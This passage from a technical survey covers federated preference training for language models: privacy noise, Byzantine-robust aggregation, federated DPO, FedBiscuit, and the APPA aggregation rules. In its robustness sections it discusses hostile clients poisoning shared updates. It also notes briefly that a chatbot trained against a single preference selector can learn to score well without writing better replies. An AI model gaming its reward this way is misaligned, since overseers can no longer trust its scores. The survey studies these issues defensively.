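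*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) directly measured group disparities under a method designed to reduce them. As the privacy guarantee tightened from none to an ε of 0.05, the disparity within clients rose from 0.019 to 0.076, and the disparity across the federation rose from 0.015 to 0.072. These increases were not visible in average accuracy, which stayed between 81% and 82%. The disparity within clients was still far below the 0.287 found with ordinary federated averaging.

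Preference training may be more sensitive to noise than these tasks. Each comparison updates the model using the difference between the gradients for the preferred and rejected replies, and Jiang and colleagues argue that noise can easily obscure this difference. They conjecture that the number of comparisons each client needs grows with 1/ε², so halving ε would require four times as many. Their test was too small to settle this, and its results rose and fell erratically as they changed ε.

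### Remedies for unequal losses

Several remedies change how gradients are clipped. Some systems adapt the clipping limit to recent gradients, but the limit can then become too low for groups whose gradients are still large. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) therefore sets a minimum for the limit. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) proposes smooth clipping to reduce how far the average turns towards the majority's direction. As in the example with 100 clients, such methods can restore a small group's relative influence without making its signal easier to distinguish from the noise.

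In another approach, PATE, separate "teacher" models learn from different parts of the data, and a student model learns only from their votes, which have noise added. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness and privacy, cites evidence that PATE affects groups less unequally than adding noise to gradients does at similar privacy levels, though some inequality remains.

Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy*, use momentum on the server to average out noise across rounds. On five heart disease datasets, their method beat federated averaging on every overall measure at an ε of about 4.2. They expect high-risk patients to benefit most because these patients' signal is weak but consistent. The overall scores do not show whether they did, and a group that takes part in only a few rounds would have little consistent signal to accumulate.

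Two other remedies could make matters worse for unusual or cautious communities. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) lets clients choose different levels of privacy and gives priority to those with looser guarantees, because their updates contain less noise. This raised accuracy by up to 10% on one set of photographs, but a community that asks for strict privacy because its data are sensitive would take part less often. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) suppresses client updates that seem unreliable or dominated by noise, and an honest client's updates could easily seem unreliable if its data are unusual.

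### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Researchers call a client Byzantine if it sends arbitrary or false updates, whether through malice or a fault. A plain average gives such a client unlimited influence, because a large enough update can move the average anywhere. Robust aggregation rules limit this by relying on the updates that most resemble one another:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
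- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum measures how far each whole update is from its nearest neighbours and keeps the single update with the smallest total.

Suppose eight clients send +1 for a parameter and two send −1. The mean is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, but the median is +1. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values also gives +1, and Krum selects one of the eight +1 updates. If a fault made the two clients send −1,000 instead, the mean would be −199.2, and all three rules would still give +1.

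This is useful protection against a fault, but if the two clients are sincere, the parameter is the same as if they had never joined. Even four dissenting clients out of ten would not change the median. Real updates have many parameters, though, and a minority may be near the middle on most of them, so it usually loses only part of its influence.

### What filters cost when nobody attacks

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tested these rules on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and no attackers. In the uneven version, clients held different digits and some digits were much rarer than others. The last column shows the effect of bucketing, a remedy that averages clients' updates in random pairs before applying the rule.

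| Aggregation rule | Evenly mixed data | Uneven data | Uneven data, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping keeps every update but limits its distance from a reference point. On uneven data, models trained with the first three filters learned only the two or three most common digits.

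Results on real hospital data are less uniform. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured each hospital's influence as a multiple of its nominal share. In a federation of four hospitals with heart disease data, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. When updates were combined by taking their median, its influence was 0.49 times its nominal share.

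Filters discount clients whose updates are unusual, and these are not always the small ones. In a federation of six centres with skin images, the largest centre was the unusual one. The median cut its influence to 0.48 of its share and increased the smallest centre's influence. Under the geometric median, accuracy at the smallest centre rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, but the federation's average score fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

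Weighting clients by size can give the largest one complete control. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the training images, so a size-weighted median always came from its update. The other five centres had almost no influence, and accuracy at one of them was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. Malkani recommends filtering updates without weights first, then applying any size weights. Centred clipping without weights had the best balance of accuracy and protection, but it still gave the Swiss hospital only 64% of its share.

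### Hostile updates and sincere disagreement

A server that receives only updates cannot always distinguish an attack from a legitimate but unusual update. This is a general mathematical limit, and Jiang and colleagues' example of a community that distrusts medical institutions is one case of it. The ten clients can illustrate the limit.

Suppose eight clients send +1, two send −1, and two of the ten are hostile. If the hostile clients are the two that sent −1, the honest average is +1. If they are two of those that sent +1, the honest average is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any single value it chooses will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. If the two clients that sent −1 had sent −9 instead, the possible honest averages would be 1 and −1.5, and the unavoidable error would rise to 1.25.

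Karimireddy and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of

δζ²/μ,

where δ is the share of hostile clients, ζ² bounds the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the share of attackers doubles this limit, while doubling the distance between honest clients quadruples it. Training for longer does not reduce it.

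Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allow for differences that grow when the model is far from its optimum. They assume that the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean is at most

G² + B²‖∇L‖²,

where ∇L is the gradient of the honest clients' average loss. If f of the n clients are hostile, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). That threshold is one half when B is 0, a third when B is 1 and a sixth when B is 2. In the last case, a federation of six hospitals could not guarantee protection against even one attacker. Below the threshold, the guaranteed error still cannot be smaller than

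(1/8μ) · f/[n − (2 + B²)f] · G².

These are worst-case results, and many real federations will do better. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error can vanish if one large model can fit every honest client's data and the remaining differences between clients are small enough. Honest updates then become more alike during training, which makes attacks easier to distinguish. This could happen when clients' data cover different cases, but not when clients give opposite answers to identical inputs.

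### Grouping clients before filtering

Bucketing averages clients' updates in random groups before filtering, which makes the filter's inputs more alike. This can help a large minority. If six clients send +1 and four send −1, the mean is 0.2 and the median is +1. If the coordinator pairs the clients at random, the median of the pair averages is 0 about 95% of the time, which is much closer to the mean. But if eight clients send +1 and two send −1, at least three of the five pairs average +1, so the median stays at +1.

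Grouping also spreads attackers' influence, since one hostile client can corrupt its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that groups of size s can multiply the hostile share by s, and that random grouping may not reduce the differences between inputs in a given round. Its alternative, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours, estimated the average of honest clients' updates more accurately, but neither method can identify which clients are honest.

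Small federations may have too few clients to group. Malkani points out that grouping is impossible with four hospitals, or with six when two might be hostile. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so it cannot protect a federation of four hospitals from even one attacker.

### Identity checks and local models

Identity checks reduce the number of attackers without requiring clients to agree with one another. They lower δ in the formula δζ²/μ. Excluding unusual clients lowers ζ² instead, but it does so by removing the differences that a plural model needs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that known institutions could take part under data-sharing agreements. This would make it harder for one attacker to pose as many clients, but a known institution can still have corrupted data. Informal communities may also lack the credentials that a hospital has.

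Jiang and colleagues' suggestions for judging the updates themselves are less promising for minorities. One uses a small set of trusted "anchor" clients to define a safe range and filters out updates that fall outside it, so the result would depend heavily on who chose the anchors. Another assumes that all honest clients' preferences lie within a certain distance of a common starting point and treats anyone further away as hostile, which would include a community with sufficiently unusual values. Jiang and colleagues accept that their filters do not solve the underlying problem.

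Keeping part of the model local avoids some of this conflict. A community can train its own adapter on judgements that a filter would remove from the shared model, and a hostile client's adapter doesn't have to affect anyone else. The shared part still needs protection, and the coordinator has less control over unsafe behaviour that a client trains into its own part.

### Human review when updates are hidden

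Unlike an automatic filter, a human reviewer could investigate an unusual update by testing the model with and without it, looking at which answers change and asking the community why it prefers them. This takes time and trust, but mistaken automatic exclusions can make a model much less accurate. When one of the two largest heart hospitals turned hostile in Malkani's tests, losing its honest data lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points under three unweighted filters. The attack itself lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

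Reviewers also need results for each client, because averages can hide large losses at a single one. One of the attacks, designed to look ordinary, did little damage on average. But with median aggregation, it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points, compared with 0.3 points with plain averaging.

Secure aggregation makes such review much harder because the coordinator sees only the sum. In the example with ten clients, the sum is 6, which gives a mean of 0.6. Ten clients that all sent 0.6 would produce the same sum, so the coordinator can't calculate the median or tell whether any clients disagreed.

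Clients can instead supply evidence about updates that stay hidden. In *SoK*, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) survey two kinds of evidence. A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing the inputs, that a calculation followed stated rules, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) can certify which program ran. They find that methods for checking aggregation are fairly mature, but that few systems check the data, and that proofs of correct training take a lot of computation and rarely work for modern models. Even a perfect proof of correct training would not show whether the ratings were sincere.

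A trusted execution environment could calculate a median without showing anyone the separate updates, but a human reviewer still couldn't examine them. One compromise would be to run secure aggregation separately within each community and show reviewers only each community's total. This could work for a language group with thousands of phones, but in a group of only two clinics, it would not hide their updates from each other.

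## Training one language model on many groups' preferences

A federation can train a language model on people's preferences in two main ways. In federated DPO, clients train copies of the model on their own comparisons between answers and return model updates. Alternatively, the coordinator sends sample answers to the groups, receives only their scores and does all the training itself. Both designs produce one model for everyone, so they need a rule for combining conflicting judgements.

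### Federated DPO

OpenFedLLM, a 2024 framework by Ye and colleagues, includes preference training, which they call "federated value alignment". They chose direct preference optimisation (DPO) because it needs no separate reward model and is more stable, which matters because an unstable training run is hard to restart across many clients. The training rounds work as in ordinary federated averaging, and only the data and the loss differ. Each example has a prompt x, a reply y⁺ that someone preferred and a reply y⁻ that they rejected.

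The client compares the model in training, π, with a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood before preference training. It calculates a margin,

m = β ln[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The margin m is positive if training has raised the preferred reply's probability by a larger factor than the rejected reply's. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). At the start the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The gradient's size is proportional to σ(−m), so a pair the model already separates well has little further effect.

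Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with no earlier value training for 100 rounds, with two of five clients taking part in each. On data about helpfulness and harmlessness, the share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 15.6% to 31.4% when a client trained alone, and to 39.0% with federated averaging. It reached 44.8% with SCAFFOLD but only 19.2% with FedProx.

These results show that federated DPO can work, but not whether it can combine different values. The researchers divided the data among the clients at random, so the clients had no systematic disagreements. They list conflicting cultural and ethical values as an open problem and suggest grouping clients with similar values.

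DPO can also exaggerate a majority's preference. In the two-community example, 76% of all comparisons favour the first reply. If training reaches its optimum, the model's odds of writing the first reply rather than the second are the reference model's odds multiplied by (0.76/0.24)^(1/β). If the reference model finds both replies equally likely, the odds are about 3 to 1 at β = 1 and about 100,000 to 1 at β = 0.1, the value Jiang and colleagues used in their test. Community B, where 80% prefer the second reply, would then almost never see that reply. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

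### Drifting reference models

The DPO loss depends on both the model being trained and a reference model. Clients with identical preferences can therefore train the shared model towards different results if they use different reference models. Jiang and colleagues call this reference drift.

Suppose 80% of the raters at each of two hospitals, A and B, prefer the first of two replies, and β is 1. Hospital A's reference model makes the first reply twice as likely as the second, and hospital B's makes it half as likely. Local training then moves A's model toward odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the first reply, and B's toward 2 to 1.

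Jiang and colleagues propose that the server send out the current shared model as everyone's new reference every few rounds. They tried this with a 16-million-parameter model, resetting the references every four rounds:

| Method | Loss after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.42 |
| Serverless, references fixed at the start | 0.55 |
| Federated, references reset together | 0.62 |
| Federated, no synchronisation | about 0.68–0.70 |
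| Serverless, references reset to neighbours' average | about 0.68–0.70 |

A loss near 0.69 means the model has learned almost nothing relative to its reference. Losses measured against a recently reset reference are only roughly comparable to losses measured against the original. Still, the best distributed result came from training with references that never changed. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every client the same fixed reference throughout training.

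Synchronising clients' references does not settle their disagreements. Jiang and colleagues illustrate drift with two clients whose preferences and references are both opposed, so their updates cancel. The updates would also cancel with a shared reference, although Jiang and colleagues write otherwise. When the model starts at a shared reference, m is 0 for both clients, so their gradients are equally strong and point in opposite directions.

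Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, analyses how disagreement affects training speed. When all clients take part, the bound on the remaining gradient includes the term 8L²η²Eκ², where L measures how quickly the gradients change, η is the learning rate, E is the number of local steps and κ² measures how much clients' gradients differ. Doubling the local steps doubles this term, and halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. Jiang also states that no algorithm can avoid a worst-case error proportional to Eκ²/S, where S is the number of clients per round. Taken literally, this conflicts with the first result, in which the error shrinks towards zero with a small enough learning rate and enough rounds. The safer conclusion is that disagreement makes a compromise slower to reach, though Jiang does not examine whether that compromise suits any of the clients.

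### FedBiscuit

Clients can also teach the coordinator what they like without training the chatbot themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, proposed a method called FedBis that works as follows:

1. Each client collects prompts, pairs of replies and its own choices between them.
2. The clients use federated averaging to train a selector, a language model that reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one.
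3. The coordinator takes prompts of its own, has the chatbot write several replies to each, and uses the selector to label the better reply in every pair.
4. The coordinator trains the chatbot on these labelled pairs with DPO.

An extended version, FedBiscuit, trains three or five selectors. From time to time, the coordinator sends all of them to every client, and each client reports its loss on each one. The coordinator then assigns each client to the selector that fits it best, while keeping group sizes within one client of each other. When the selectors disagree about which of two replies is better, FedBiscuit uses the majority's choice. Using several selectors also makes it harder for a chatbot to score well without writing better replies, which it can learn to do with a single selector.

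In the main test, another language model compared the chatbots' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. The table shows how often that model preferred the chatbot's summary, with the best selector for each method.

| Training | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Federated DPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis | 86.7% | 91.9% |
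| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 83.8% | 91.3% |

Federated DPO made Gemma much worse. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because the clients' stored comparisons were of text unlike anything the model would generate, so training on them did not teach it how to improve its own replies. A community with an archive of old judgements could have the same problem, and having a selector label new replies from the model is a sensible way to avoid it.

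However, these scores measure the chatbot's general quality, not how well it serves different groups. The 53 clients in this test were annotators who had met regularly to reach a consensus. For a second test, of question answering, the researchers simulated 200 clients by dividing Reddit data by topic and used the number of likes as the measure of preference. FedBiscuit gave LLaMA-2 its best result in this second test, raising the share of its answers that beat GPT-4's from 4.8% before training to 5.6%.

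FedBiscuit's voting gives little protection to a minority. With 60 clients and three selectors, each selector serves 20 clients, so six clients with an unusual view must share one with 14 others. Even if 20 like-minded clients get a selector to themselves, the other two selectors can outvote it on every pair of responses.

### Returning scores instead of updates

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine developed the second design, in which groups score the coordinator's answers. It relies on a small model that reads some of a group's survey answers and predicts how the group would divide among the options of a new question. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained this predictor by federated averaging in *PluralLLM*. Each client was one group from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The training weighted groups by the size of their datasets and left the chatbot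 itself unchanged.

The researchers trained on 60% of the groups and tested on the rest. Federated training gave alignment scores about 4% higher than central training, with almost the same fairness between groups. They also report that it converged 46% faster, but this compares 634 federated rounds with 1,180 central passes through the data. Each round included six local passes, so every group trained for about 3,800 passes, more than three times as many as in the central run. The extra training may also explain some of the 4% gain. The predictor worked for groups that took no part in training it, which is better evidence than the speed or the higher scores.

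In later work, the researchers used this predictor to train a chatbot:

1. The coordinator first fine-tunes the chatbot on the most common answer to each question across all groups.
2. It gives the chatbot a batch of survey questions. For each one, the chatbot estimates the share of people who would choose each option, or ranks the options.
3. The coordinator sends the questions and the chatbot's answers to every group.
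4. Each group runs the predictor with a few of its own survey answers, compares the prediction with the chatbot's answer, and returns a score for how closely they match.
5. The coordinator combines the groups' scores into a single reward and adjusts the chatbot to earn more of it. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

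Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. The groups don't train the chatbot or send any parameters during this stage, so taking part requires little bandwidth or computing power.

The scores can still reveal a group's opinions. One measure, based on Wasserstein distance, starts at 1 and subtracts the amount of probability that would have to move between options, weighted by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. If a coordinator submits "100% yes" on a yes-or-no question, the score equals the group's predicted share of yes answers. Secure aggregation could hide individual scores if the coordinator needed only their average, but the alternatives to averaging in these studies depend on each group's own score.

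### Average, minimum and adaptive rules

Let r_g be the score that group g gives an answer, and let N be the number of groups. The two simplest ways to set the reward R are the average and the minimum:

R = (1/N) Σ_g r_g

R = min_g r_g.

The average rule lets a gain for one group offset an equal loss to another. Under the minimum rule, only the lowest score counts.

The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly in the past. The coordinator keeps a running score h_g for each group, which after every batch becomes 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the group's latest average score. The group's weight is

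α_g = exp[(1 − h_g)/T] / Σ_k exp[(1 − h_k)/T],

where T, the temperature, is 0.1. The reward is then

R = ln[(1/N) Σ_g exp(α_g r_g)].

Suppose three groups have past scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The values of (1 − h_g)/T are 1, 2 and 4, and their exponentials are 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6. Dividing each exponential by the total of 64.7 gives weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If the groups' current scores equal their past ones, the third group has about 89% of the influence on the chatbot, so the rule is almost the same as taking the minimum. With past scores of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, the weights would be 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, and the rule would be close to taking the average.

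The coordinator switches to the plain average when the groups' scores are already similar. It judges this with a fairness index, the average over all questions of

1 / [1 + (s/r̄)²],

where r̄ is the mean of the groups' scores on a question and s is their standard deviation. The index is 1 when all groups give the same score. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, it is about 0.97.

### The first comparison of the rules

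*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) compared four aggregation rules on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. One was a maximum rule, which counts only the highest score. The 2,554 questions came from the Pew surveys, and each country was one client.

The choice of rule made little difference when the chatbot estimated shares and the groups scored it by Wasserstein distance. The average, minimum and adaptive rules all had an average error of 0.05 and a worst-group error of 0.06, while the maximum rule had an average error of 0.03 and a worst-group error of 0.07. The adaptive rule probably matched the average rule because, in this study, it became a plain average whenever the fairness index reached 0.9, and the index was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning began.

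The rules differed more when the chatbot ranked the options. The researchers scored these rankings with what they call a Borda reward, which gives credit for each option in exactly the right place, and the most for getting first place right.

| Rule | Average score | Worst-group score | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
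| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score and the average rule had the best worst-group score, which is the reverse of what the two rules should do. Srewa and colleagues report a worst-group score of 0.61 for the adaptive rule, but in their table that number is the average score. The study therefore gives little support to their conclusion that adaptive weighting protects the worst-served group.

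### APPA

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) then tested the adaptive rule more widely in *APPA* (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment), using three models with 0.6, 2 and 3 billion parameters. They raised the threshold for switching to the average from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the adaptive weights would stay in use for most of training. They also added OpinionQA, a set of American surveys whose groups are demographic, such as Protestants, Republicans or people earning over $100,000.

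Each cell below gives the average score across groups, then the worst group's score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares | Gemma 2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| | Llama 3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| | Qwen 0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
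| Countries, ranking | Gemma 2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| | Llama 3B | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| | Qwen 0.6B | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |
| American groups, shares | Gemma 2B | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
| | Llama 3B | 0.859, 0.824 | 0.856, 0.811 | 0.872, 0.841 |
| American groups, ranking | Gemma 2B | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |
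| | Llama 3B | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |
| | Qwen 0.6B | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.450, 0.230 |

The paper's headline result is that APPA improved worst-group alignment by up to 28% over the average rule. That figure comes from Gemma's ranking of the country questions, where the worst-group score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with the average rule. The score was 0.434 before any training, so APPA raised it by only 6%, and most of the 28% difference comes from the average rule lowering it.

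APPA did best on every country task but not on several of the American ones. When the smallest model estimated shares for American groups, its average score was 0.780 with APPA and 0.823 with the minimum rule. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. APPA did not have the best worst-group score for any of the three models in the ranking task for American groups. The minimum rule was better for Llama, and the initial fine-tuning on majority answers was slightly better for Gemma (0.318) and Qwen (0.239). These scores are all low, since a random ranking of four options would average 0.25.

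Where APPA did best, its gains may come more from better optimisation than from a better balance between groups. Training with the average rule directly optimises the average score, so another rule should beat it on that measure only if that training fell short of its optimum or carried over less well to new questions. In the smallest model's country test, training with the average rule slightly lowered the average score, from 0.730 to 0.726. The minimum rule also has a weakness that the table does not show. It selects the lowest-scoring group separately for each question, rather than the group with the lowest score overall.

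The fairness index deserves less weight than the alignment scores. On the country questions about shares, the index was 0.030 to 0.032 lower for the average rule than for the minimum rule with every model and measure, although the two rules' alignment scores were often almost identical. The paper does not explain why the gap was so consistent.

### One answer for every country

With Gemma, APPA scored 0.88 or 0.89 for each of eight countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Germany and the United States. The chatbot gave only one answer to each question, and that same answer was scored for every country. This is because the prompt was about which options "a typical group is more likely to choose" and never named the group.

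In the two-community example, if the chatbot estimates that 55% say yes, it is 35 percentage points too low for A and 35 too high for B. Its Wasserstein score is 0.65 for both, so the fairness index is a perfect 1. The index would also be 1 if the prompt named the community and the chatbot answered 90% for A and 20% for B, so it doesn't distinguish an equal compromise from an accurate answer for each group. Under the average rule, any estimate from 20% to 90% scores 0.65, so the even compromise ranks no higher than an answer that suits only one community.

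On the main measure for the country questions, large errors also lower the score only a little. The measure is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If a country splits 90–10 and the chatbot predicts 50–50, the score is still about 0.85, close to APPA's average for Gemma. A chatbot can therefore score high for every country while making large errors about some of them.

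APPA trains a chatbot that is a compromise between countries. The chatbot is not steerable, nor is it distributionally pluralistic, since its answers are not tied to any stated group. It could be useful for a service that must give everyone the same answer, but it would do little for a community that wants the model to reflect its own values.

#### Simulated groups and predicted opinions

No community took part in these experiments. The researchers held the survey data and simulated each country or demographic group as one client. This allows a controlled comparison of the rules, but it leaves out the work of reaching a group's members and deciding who may answer for them. Using shares as the target preserves the size of a country's minority opinions, which a single majority answer would not, but it does not show whether those opinions come from a particular region, religion or generation.

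Srewa and colleagues also used the PluralLLM predictor's estimates as the correct answers in both training and the final test, because many countries had not answered every question. A chatbot that reproduced the predictor's mistakes would therefore score well. If the predictor makes countries look more alike than they are, as fine-tuned language models did in the survey studies described earlier, one answer will appear to suit them all better than it does.

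All the tasks were multiple choice. A chatbot may learn to estimate how people would answer a question about religion and still give a grieving user the same advice it would have given before. In the 2025 comparison, Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew questions may be relatively easy to align across groups, and they call for tests with sharper conflicts, other models and open-ended tasks. In APPA, they add that designing a group's score for long-form writing is an unsolved problem.

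### The aggregation rule as a value judgement

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, shows that reasonable rules can give different results from the same votes. Better data and larger models would therefore not settle which rule to use. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which gives priority to the largest head-to-head victories, puts B first.

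Standard preference training already has a rule for combining people's preferences. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) restates a known result that the usual loss for training reward models ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, even though three of the five people rank blue first.

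Whether that is a fault depends on what the group wants. Borda's choice of red is a sensible compromise, because red is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people. A group that believes a majority should get its first choice would reject it. Federated DPO uses a loss of the same form. It also weights each community in proportion to the number of comparisons it supplies, which is a second judgement about how to combine preferences.

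No rule for combining rankings has every property that people might want. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to preference training. Arrow proved that if a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects any preference that everyone shares, and ranks two options without regard to what people think of a third, then it lets one person decide everything. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes such theorems as more a warning than a direct proof about alignment, partly because the conditions of training differ from those of an election.

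The average, minimum and adaptive rules avoid Arrow's result by using scores instead of rankings, but they depend on a score of 0.8 meaning the same thing for every group. APPA applies the same formula to every group, so a country cannot indicate that an error about religion matters more to it than an error about trade.

Choosing the temperature is another value judgement because, like choosing q in q-FFL, it depends partly on how much the better-served groups should give up. If three groups have past scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 at a temperature of 0.1, but 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39 at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature gives most of the weight to the worst-served group, while the higher one spreads it almost equally. Srewa and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.1 and left a fuller exploration to later work.

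The adaptive rule also gives groups a reason to understate their satisfaction. If the first group reported scores that lowered its past average from 0.9 to 0.5, its weight would rise from 0.04 to 0.71. The simulated groups could not do this because a fixed formula calculated their scores, but real organisations that choose their own scores could.

Several researchers have begun to question whether groups with conflicting preferences should share one model. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) notes that a single model may not satisfy every client when preferences differ. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), clients keep their own reward models, and a jointly trained router chooses which of these models should score each answer. This method still trains one shared language model, but without averaging the clients' preferences.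 Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, go further and give each client a private adapter.

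## Keeping part of the model local

A federation can serve communities that disagree if it shares only part of the model. In the two-community example, 90% of A and 20% of B want the family present for a grave diagnosis, and the shared model predicts 76% for both. Suppose instead that the communities share only a score for "yes", measured in log-odds, and each adds its own private number to it. The shared score is 1.15, which corresponds to 76%. If A adds 1.04 and B subtracts 2.54, their models predict 90% and 20%, and neither community has any excess loss.

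The private number adds information about who is asking, which the shared model lacked. But a chatbot has to answer thousands of questions, and subtracting 2.54 every time would only make B's model answer "no" more often. The local part has to learn more general patterns in what B's members prefer, usually from far less data than the shared part has.

### A local model tied to the shared one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, give every client a complete model of its own and penalise it for moving away from the shared one. Client k's personal model v_k minimises

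F_k(v_k) + (λ/2)‖v_k − w*‖²,

where F_k is the client's ordinary loss, w* is the shared model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 each client trains alone, and as λ grows the personal models approach the shared one. For the two communities, with the shared model at 0.76, the personal models give these probabilities of yes:

| λ | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
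| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Very large | 0.76 | 0.76 |

B's most likely answer changes from yes to no once λ falls below about 0.26.

In each round, a client trains one copy of the shared model w_t in the usual way and sends back the change. It also takes several steps on its personal model,

v_k ← v_k − η(∇F_k(v_k) + λ(v_k − w_t)),

and keeps the result. Ditto therefore needs no more communication than federated averaging. The penalty looks like the one in FedProx, but FedProx still produces a single model for everyone.

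Li and colleagues designed Ditto to ease the conflict between helping badly served clients and filtering out attackers. A client with a personal model depends less on the shared one, so it suffers less if the shared model serves it badly or is corrupted by an attacker. Averaged over their datasets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 percentage points more accurate for honest clients than the strongest robust method. It also reduced the variance in accuracy between devices by about 10% compared with leading fairness methods, at similar or better accuracy.

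Choosing λ is hardest for small, unusual clients. A client with few examples needs a large λ because its own data are unreliable, but a large λ ties it to a shared model that mostly reflects other clients' data.

### Shared layers, local layers and WorldLM

Ditto requires each client to store two full models. Other methods divide one model into shared and local parts. A common approach is to average the early layers, which turn the input into general features, and let each client keep its own final layers, which turn those features into an answer. The local part can also be an adapter.

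*Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2024) uses this division in WorldLM, a system of nested federations. Organisations join a regional server, which is a client of a higher server. Each region can then follow its own privacy law, for example by adding noise only where its members need it. Everyone shares most of the model, but the last one to three blocks of layers differ from place to place. A server combines its members' versions of these blocks, giving more weight to those with similar parameters. It can also send a block that doesn't fit its neighbours to another group where it fits better.

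One test put French and Italian web text in one group and Bulgarian and Ukrainian in another. Others grouped English web pages with Wikipedia, and medical abstracts with full medical papers. The table shows average perplexity on the participants' own kinds of text, where lower is better.

| Text | Parameters | WorldLM | Standard federation | Each participant alone | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
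| Four languages | 250 million | 80.5 | 153.3 | 45.5 | 72.2 |
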